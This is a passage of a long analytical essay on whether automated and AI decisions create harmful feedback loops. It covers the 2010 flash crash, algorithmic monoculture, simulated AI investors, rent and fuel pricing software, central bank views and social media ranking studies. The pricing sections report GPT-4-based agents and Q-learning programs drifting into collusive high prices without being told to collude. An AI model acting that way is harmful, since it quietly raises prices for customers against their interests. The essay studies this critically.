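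Resilience requires time to respond, and tight coupling reduces that time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks require superhuman speed, and that engineers can give those to narrow automated tools while people control the system as a whole. They also point out that after the 2010 flash crash, regulators added circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. This kind of resilience depends on a delay built in beforehand, so an institution has to anticipate that it will need time, even if it cannot predict what for. Lodge (2009), a political scientist, makes the related point that different technologies need different organizational responses to the accidents Perrow describes.

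Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the argument about slow organizations also does not cover attackers, since a criminal can use a new model without redesigning a workplace. They rely instead on defenders having the same tools. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders came to use them to fix their own systems. They accept that early internet worms briefly upset this balance, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now. They still prefer resilience to restricting models, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones and a cheaper training method could make the restrictions useless.

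### Who pays for the learning

Wildavsky counts gains and losses for society as a whole, but the people harmed by trial and error are often not the ones who profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an old problem with a known remedy. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety while others bore the cost, and in their account this ended once regulation made the companies bear it. They also suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, and strengthening the safety net for people who lose work.

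Those remedies require governments to act. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure. They also acknowledge that restrictions on AI companies appeal to people because the companies create the risk, whereas resilience spreads the work over many agencies and organizations that did not. A public office struggling with many AI-written requests has few staff to spare for redesigning its rules. Jackson's (2026) essay for the research organization RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presents resilience as a core element of competitive national AI strategy, which gives governments a self-interested reason to fund it.

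### The speed of AI in 2026

The main dispute with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is over how fast AI will be adopted. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

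Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people use it or for what. They cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is too large for both surveys to have measured the same thing. The lower figure is better evidence about reliance on AI for diagnosis, but it is old for this field.

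The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use their own models. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models cannot remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. In August 2026 they also published an essay, listed in *At a glance*, arguing that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan still expected the large effects to take "decades, not months or years" in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel agrees with them about users. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he calls people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

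Even if AI spreads slowly on average, it may spread too fast for a particular institution. Suppose officials need two years to notice a harm and change a rule. In that time, a harm that doubles every two years becomes twice as large, while one that doubles every three months becomes 256 times as large, unless it reaches some limit first. Toner's buffers have the same weakness. A gap of a few months between closed and open models is long enough for a software company that can issue a fix in days, but not for a legislature.

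### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale", and they name some evidence that would count against their view. They call the adoption rate of new AI applications a key metric, because regulators could act too late if AI is adopted rapidly in consequential work. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easier to test, though they admit it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. They also want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into a warning system for capabilities that could transform whole fields. If AI reached those capabilities, their claims about outside barriers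 would be much harder to defend.

The core of the thesis is harder to refute, because both fast and slow change could fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a causal account of how AI affects society, separate from any forecast, and acknowledge that many readers find it "almost tautological". *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) proposes a sharper test: whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, and do it better. Narayanan and Kapoor would not think this test settles what will happen to jobs, because they expect people to move to new tasks as machines take over the old ones.

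The two camps have agreed on some precautions anyway. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers support keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, along with independent audits and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. Researchers could test adaptation more simply by recording, for each harm, when someone first reported it publicly, when an effective response began, and how much the harm grew in between. If that growth keeps getting larger from one harm to the next, institutions are falling behind, even if they eventually respond to every harm.

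## Do automated decisions make markets move together?

Financial markets are a good place to test the four views because exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a crash second by second. If Perrow is right, a crash should come from ordinary events combining in a way nobody had anticipated. Leveson would expect investigators to find a missing limit that someone could have specified in advance. On the feedback view, selling leads to more selling even though every program works, and the size of the fall depends on how strongly each round of sales causes the next. People who trust institutions to adapt would expect exchanges to add protections after each episode, and later episodes to do less damage.

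The best-documented case is from 2010 and involved fairly simple trading programs. Most of what researchers know about newer AI systems in finance comes from simulations, although there is real-world evidence on software that sets fuel and rent prices.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins its account with one large sale of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of big US companies. The price of these contracts follows the index, so an investor who owns many shares can sell futures to protect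 against a fall without selling the shares.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, buy many of the contracts. So do arbitrageurs, who buy the futures and sell the matching shares, which carries the selling into the stock market. |
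| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell some of what they bought. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
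| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price stabilizes, and soon it begins to rise. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Many individual shares still have few buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the drop. |

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it finished the whole order in about 20 minutes. The company had sold 75,000 contracts once before in the previous year, using some manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours.

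### Volume as an outside fact

Whoever chose the 9% rule treated volume as a measure of how much selling the rest of the market could absorb. That works for a small order, but this one was large enough to change the volume the program was tracking. The economist Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that traders who passed contracts around like a "hot potato" caused an explosion in volume, which made the program sell faster.

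Some invented numbers show how strong the loop can be. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. A program selling 9% of that, or 1,800 a minute, would take about 42 minutes to sell 75,000. Now suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Each sale then adds five contracts to the volume, and a minute later the program sells 9% of those five. Each contract sold therefore leads to g = 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 more, which is the gain of the loop. Volume settles at 20,000/(1 − 0.45), or about 36,400 contracts a minute, and the program finishes in 23 minutes. If each contract changed hands 12 times, g would be 1.08 and volume would keep growing until something else stopped it.

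The number of people who want to hold the contracts is the same in all these cases, so the program sold fastest when its sales were hardest to absorb.

Leveson's account fits the trigger well. The missing constraint was a limit on price or speed, and the company's earlier sale shows that people in the business knew how to impose one. The feedback view better explains why the fall grew, since the selling program and the high-frequency programs all did roughly what their owners intended. The tight coupling between futures and shares, which carried the selling from one market to the other within minutes, supports Perrow's view. But the evidence for his stronger claim, that nobody could have prevented such an event, is weak, because a five-second pause in trading was enough to steady the E-mini.

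### Disputes over the official account

The CME rejected the emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange called the seller's orders legitimate hedging and said that the mood of the market was evident well before they arrived. It added that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while they were running. The 9% figure is a weak defense because the program's rule kept its share near 9% however much it sold, so the figure would have been much the same whether the sale was harmless or disastrous.

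In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with a code for each account. They found that high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, tending to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling. This weakens the popular story that trading machines began behaving abnormally. Other short-term intermediaries, whom they call market makers, behaved differently during the crash. The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. However, the official report drew partly on an early version of this work, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

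Kirilenko and colleagues also list disagreements among later researchers. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute at once against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders did. They also suggested that the link between the E-mini and the main fund tracking the S&P 500 may have broken down during the crash. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the sale. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market on many days, including May 6. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel.

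If Nanex is right, the program put less downward pressure on prices than the regulators thought. The loop between volume and selling exists whichever side is right in these disputes, but it is unclear how much of the fall the loop caused.

### One model, many users

The programs of 2010 belonged to many firms and followed different strategies, but AI might make such programs more alike because many firms build on the same few models. A monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or very similar models, data or rules. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes monoculture among companies choosing job applicants and shows that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than the method it replaces.

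In an invented example, two companies each want to hire one engineer, and exactly one of the hundreds of applicants is outstanding. A company's own interviewers identify her 50% of the time. A commercial screening program identifies her 70% of the time, but when it misses her, it misses her for every company that uses it. A coin toss decides which company chooses first. The table gives a company's chance of hiring her.

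| The company uses | The other company uses interviewers | The other company uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The program | 52.5% | 35% |

Both companies buy the program because it is the better choice whatever the other does. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, and one of them hires her 70% of the time. If both had used their own interviewers, each would have had a 37.5% chance, and one of them would have hired her 75% of the time. This is because two independent evaluations, each with a 50% chance of picking her, are more likely to succeed than a single evaluation with a 70% chance.

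When investors share a mistake, their trades also move the price, and this can happen without AI. In October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion of US shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds that held similar positions all cut them at once. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites both episodes as precedents for AI agents that manage people's savings.

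### A run on a simulated fund

Whether AI investors act alike may depend on how they learn. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank, May 2026) simulates a mutual fund in which several AI investors each decide whether to redeem their shares or stay. If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do, and if the investments are good enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay.

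One group of investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method common in trading software. The program keeps a score for each action, moves that score a little toward every new result, and mostly takes the action with the highest score. All the Q-learning investors withdrew their money from the fund, even when its investments were strong and there was no reason to leave.

Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also never sit on a cold one. In an invented example, redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.3 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.17. The program moves its score for staying 30% of the way toward each new result. After a run of good years, that score is 1.3. One failure cuts it to 0.91, below the 1 it gets from redeeming, so the program redeems from then on. It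 gets no evidence that the failure was bad luck unless it happens to try staying again.

The other group consisted of large language models, which decided by reasoning from a written description. They never redeemed when the investments were strong. When the investments were of intermediate strength, the models were unpredictable, and identical models with identical instructions made different decisions. Anand and colleagues analyzed the models' written reasoning and found that they expected different things from the other investors. Economic theory gives no single answer in that range, because it makes sense to stay if others stay and to leave if others leave.

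Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. The models' expectations became more alike, and the models took the same action. The Q-learning programs did not respond to this information.

These results suggest that agents can share a model without making the same decisions. Copies of one language model disagreed when the situation was ambiguous, while programs that had learned separately all withdrew from the fund. But the game simulates a single fund with no outside buyers, and it leaves out the ways a real trading agent would combine the two methods. A language model's choices also depend on its training, and nobody knows how closely its choices in a one-page game match those it would make with real money.

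### Model providers or trading rules

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a different setting, in which AI agents manage the savings of many ordinary clients. The paper starts with a formula for how many independent investors such a crowd is equivalent to.

Kohli assumes that a share h of the variation in each agent's market views comes from the client's personal circumstances, and the rest from the AI model. Part of what comes from the model, ρ, is common to all the leading models, because they learn from similar data. The remainder is common only to clients of the same provider. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, which is the sum of the squared market shares. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

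(1 − h) × C, where C = ρ + (1 − ρ) × H.

With very many clients, the effective number of independent investors is one divided by this correlation, or 1/[(1 − h)C]. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use and the next had 10.9%, so H was about 0.66. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes a ρ of 0.48 from another simulation study of language models that trade.

1. C = 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 = 0.82.
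2. The average correlation is 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49.
3. The effective number is 1/0.49, or about 2.0.

Millions of clients would therefore have about as much variety of opinion as two people. More providers would help only up to a point.

| Market for models | H | Effective number of independent investors |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Models that companies buy, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
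| Ten providers of equal size | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Countless tiny providers | 0 | 3.5 |

The ceiling of 3.5 depends only on ρ and h, the least certain numbers in the formula. Kohli also cites a measured correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of financial sentiment. If ρ were that high, even perfect variety among providers would give only 2.1.

In Kohli's full simulation, the agents mostly did not sell together, even though they held few distinct opinions. The simulated market has 20 large US companies with price histories from 1990 to 2022. Each agent adjusts its client's holdings according to its views. Half the agents also have a rule that reduces their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves them after a 15% loss. In the worst 1% of cases, agents managing 5% of the market together pushed the whole market down by about 1.4% over five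 days.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the agents' market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading once it gets heavy | −35% |
| Varied settings in the automatic selling rules | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and varied rules together | −63% |

Variety among providers doesn't prevent market-wide falls because agents' opinions mostly move money between companies. An agent that likes one share sells another to buy it, so agents with the same opinion crowd into the same shares without leaving the market. They push the whole market down only when they cut their holdings at the same moment, and their automatic rules make them do so because the rules all respond to the same volatility. Each rule protects the client who has it, but causes harm when everyone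 has the same one.

Monoculture still made a problem at one provider more damaging. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market. In 2020 they deepened a 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points, but in 2008 and 2022 the low point was no worse, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. If this is right, the danger is in fast crashes. The simulation also has a feedback loop like the one in the flash crash, but the loop stays weak because the simulation assumes that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. That assumption makes runaway selling unlikely from the start. When Kohli let price moves grow in proportion to sales and gave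 every agent the automatic rules, the selling was several times larger at high levels of adoption.

The agents in the simulation follow rules and are not language models, and Kohli acknowledges that data on real trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who would spot the agents' selling and profit by buying, or by selling ahead of it. The ranking of the remedies is probably more reliable than the estimated sizes of their effects. The combined measures cut selling by 59–70% under all 14 alternative assumptions Kohli tried, although all 14 are variations on the same model.

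Judging from both simulations, giving agents different information may not stop them from acting together. In Anand and colleagues' fund, private information made the language models act more alike. In Kohli's market, more personal opinions raised market-wide selling slightly, by 3–6%. Disagreement about which shares to buy apparently makes little difference when the agents share the same rule for leaving.

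### Software that learns to keep prices high

Markets can also move together slowly, with no crash, if sellers' software learns to avoid competition. In a 2020 study, Calvano and three other economists had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually raised prices again.

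That response makes high prices last. In an invented example, two shops each earn 10 a day at the high price. A shop that undercuts earns 15 for one day. If the rival then cuts its price for four days, during which each earns 6, the first shop has gained 5 and lost 16. A program that has tried this often enough stops undercutting. Anand and colleagues note that sellers who coordinate on high prices all gain, whereas in their own result the investors who ran from the fund all lost. Customers pay for the sellers' gain, and a shop that tests its pricing software on its own profits will count the high prices as a success.

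The German petrol market offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Stations there report their price changes to a public authority, and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and two colleagues used sudden changes in how stations set prices to identify those that had probably adopted the software. Adopters' margins rose by about 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

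This study is the strongest evidence in the section that software can raise rivals' prices together in a real market. If the software had only improved pricing, it should also have helped stations that adopted it alone or had no rival, but it did not. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not examine how it worked.

Language models may need less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pricing decisions to agents built on GPT-4, then a leading model. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although their instructions did not ask for collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions shifted prices considerably, so a company could choose a phrase that sounds harmless and affect its competitors' customers without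 knowing it. These results also come from a simulation, with far fewer sellers than most markets have.

### RealPage and the price of rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a daily rent for each vacant apartment. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company over its use of confidential data from competing landlords. Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, said that RealPage was "replacing competition with coordination", according to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). RealPage's lawyer answered that the data include actual rents, which are typically lower than advertised ones, and that using them had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments.

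The case differs from Calvano's simulation because the landlords' software had a common supplier and, the plaintiffs allege, pooled their private information. It resembles the flash crash in that a landlord who uses the software sees competitors' rents as facts about the outside market, although some of those competitors are following the same software. Suppose the software raises its recommendation by $5 for every $10 that competitors' average rent rises. If every competitor uses it, g is 0.5 and an increase eventually doubles. If a third of them use it and the others ignore the change, g is about 0.17 and the increase grows by only a fifth. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage for roughly a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and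 Durham. With these invented numbers, the loop alone would have a small effect there, and the case for harm rests more on whether sharing data made landlords less willing to compete.

No court has decided that question. The litigation had three main strands by late 2026:

- A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. As proposed in 2025, the terms let it train the software on nonpublic data that are at least a year old.
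- A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval on October 15 to $359.9 million in settlements between renters and 41 landlords, who deny breaking the law. According to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, the renters' case against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues.
- North Carolina's own case was still active in May. In the Tennessee litigation, the judge refused in October to let state attorneys general join the settlement talks but said he would consider their objections to a possible deal, as Beck (2026), in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, reported.

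California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed their own. These laws give the adaptation view some support, but the response took a long time. The renters' class covers leases from October 2018, their lawsuits began in 2022, and the first nationwide limits on RealPage's data came in 2026. The one-year rule is interesting because it leaves the software in place but adds a delay to the loop.

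### What supervisors said

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered what might happen if many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

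Expectations probably changed more than the evidence did. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. In *Agents of change* (2026), she added that regulators had not designed their rules for autonomous agents and that a human is unlikely to be able to approve every action. Simpler machine learning is already widespread, and Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on it account for 60–70% of US share trading. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate which features of an agent lead to herding. The Bank of England had earlier rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's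 *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said on November 16 that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behavior and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. He also warned that AI agents legitimately acting for bank customers could withdraw deposits fast enough to speed up a bank run. CNA reported that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve had surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their main worries were cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in AI earnings, so the figure is weak evidence about herding.

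### Circuit breakers

Nearly every supervisor now wants to rely more on circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, published its advisers' report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025). The report suggests that authorities may need circuit breakers that cover more of the market and act more often, probably with the help of AI. Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

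The flash crash is good evidence that a pause can work. It also shows the limits of pausing only one market, since many of the worst trades in individual shares came after E-mini prices had begun to recover. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely, and that trading may move to countries with looser rules. AI agents could make the volatility worse if many of them learn to sell before the halt.

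Kohli's results suggest combining a loose cap on the agents' trading with slower trades and varied rules. The tightest cap cut market-wide selling by 59% on its own, but it was in force on more than half of all trading days, when it would have interfered with a lot of harmless trading. In the combination, the looser cap was in force on only 0.7% of days. It then works as a backstop, and most of the reduction in selling comes from the varied rules. No authority currently requires such variety, and a firm has little reason to choose a rule that is worse for its own client just to differ from its competitors. In the simulation the cost to clients was too small to measure, so a requirement might not meet much resistance.

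### Which observations would settle the question

Share prices alone are unlikely to show whether automated decisions make markets move together. In Kohli's simulation, ordinary five-day market moves have a standard deviation of about 2.7%, while the agents' push is about 1.4% in the worst 1% of cases. Annual volatility rises only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they hold 15% of the market. Researchers looking only at prices could wait years for enough crashes to detect the effect.

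Common causes also make it hard to tell whether automated decisions make markets move together. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank of England warned in July 2026 that a fall in AI shares could be worse because many investors hold similar positions and have borrowed to buy them. In such a fall, AI agents and human investors would sell at the same time, and the agents' selling would look like the result of a monoculture even if each agent were reacting sensibly to bad news.

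Supervisors could separate these explanations if they had records of which orders came from AI agents, and which provider and selling rule each agent used. Kohli shows that trading platforms could report totals from these records to a supervisor without revealing any client's trades. When one provider's service fails for an hour, supervisors could check whether selling by other providers' clients stays as closely matched as before. When a provider replaces its model, they could check whether its clients' trades shift together while everyone else's do not. A platform could also assign selling thresholds to clients at random and compare the groups in the next fast fall. The rules are the problem if clients with the same threshold sell together whichever model they use, as Kohli predicts, and the model is the problem if clients of the same provider sell together whatever their threshold.

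Developers' own tests will not show whether automated decisions make markets move together. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that let AI trading agents act in a historical, simulated or live market, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. A test without these costs assumes the agent can trade at the quoted price, and even a test that includes them usually cannot show what happens when a million copies of the agent place the same order.

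## Do feedback loops in the supply of information grow or fade?

The flash crash took minutes, but changes in what people read and write take months or years. If harm accumulates through feedback, each round of use should leave the supply of information slightly worse, and the worse supply should shape the next round. If institutions adapt, a platform losing users or a website losing income, for example, should notice the damage and repair it, and the harm should level off. The outcome again depends on the gain, g, the share of each change that returns in the next round.

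Researchers have studied three loops of this kind. Social media feeds change what people post, AI models train on text that other models wrote, and AI answers draw readers away from the websites that supply the answers.

### Ranking and what people post

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, comments, shares and time spent. People who post for a living watch which posts reach the most readers and write more posts like those. The ranking software then learns from readers' reactions to the new posts. This loop does harm if the software ranks hostile or misleading posts higher and writers respond by producing more of them.

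The best evidence about writers comes from internal Facebook documents described in Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between friends and family, but the documents show that the company was also worried about a fall in comments and other activity. A post got one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. These points were then multiplied by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

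In an invented example, a recipe scores 550 points from 400 likes and five long comments, while an attack on a rival party scores 1,600 points from 100 likes, 60 angry faces and 40 long comments. Comments from people who object to the attack count as much as comments from people who agree with it.

Publishers and politicians noticed the effects of Facebook's new ranking. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and that the team gave the new ranking as the reason. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

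These accounts are valuable because the writers explain why they changed. But the 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and publishers had reasons to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, fell 13% in the first half of 2018. Outside data fit the complaints. According to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change*, articles on divisive topics had increased about a year after the change, and angry reactions dominated many pages. Those data cannot show what would have happened under the old ranking. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

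Facebook adapted slowly and only in part. Its data scientists had traced the problem partly to a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for civic and health information. Zuckerberg would not extend the fix widely if it materially reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. By October 2020, 18 months after the report on the Polish party, Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry emoji from five to zero (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A year later, the Confederation, a Polish party, had not noticed much effect.

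### Experiments on readers

Outside researchers have found it easier to study what the software favors and how readers respond. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each user and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the posts in random order. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), and more hostility toward the opposing party, by 0.24.

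In a study by Milli and colleagues, readers felt worse about the other party after reading the ranked posts, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also preferred the newest political posts to those the software chose, by 0.18 standard deviations, which makes it hard to argue that the software simply gave people what they wanted. The study measured these feelings at only one point in time, though, so it cannot show whether they lasted.

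A longer experiment on Bluesky found the same tendency. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and his co-authors randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. But its users did not post, like or share differently, so the study found no sign that ordinary users passed the change on.

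Experiments on attitudes have mostly found small effects or none. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied more than 20,000 users on each platform. They moved some to newest-first feeds for three months and left the rest on the default ranking. George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users with newest-first feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

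A more targeted change did have an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. An AI model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. For some participants, the extension moved posts with at least four signs down the feed, and for others it added more of them. People who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The uncertainty range for the warmer group is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny.

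The effect also appears to hold in a longer test. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced an index of hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, which shows that a platform could reduce hostility a little without losing much of its audience.

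### Why turning off the ranking proves less than it seems

The null results on Facebook and Instagram do not rule out an earlier effect of ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American X users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. But neither switch changed hostility between the parties, so lasting changes in whom people follow cannot explain every null result.

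An experiment on individual readers also leaves writers' incentives almost unchanged. Suppose an attack post reaches 30,000 readers and a constructive post reaches 10,000. If researchers hide attack posts from 1% of readers, the attack post still reaches 29,700, and a party's social media team has no reason to change its plans. If the platform reduced the reach of every attack post below 10,000, the team might write something else. So the newest-first feed in these experiments is full of posts by people who had already adapted to the ranking. A test on one driver missed the navigation app's effect on the side street for the same reason.

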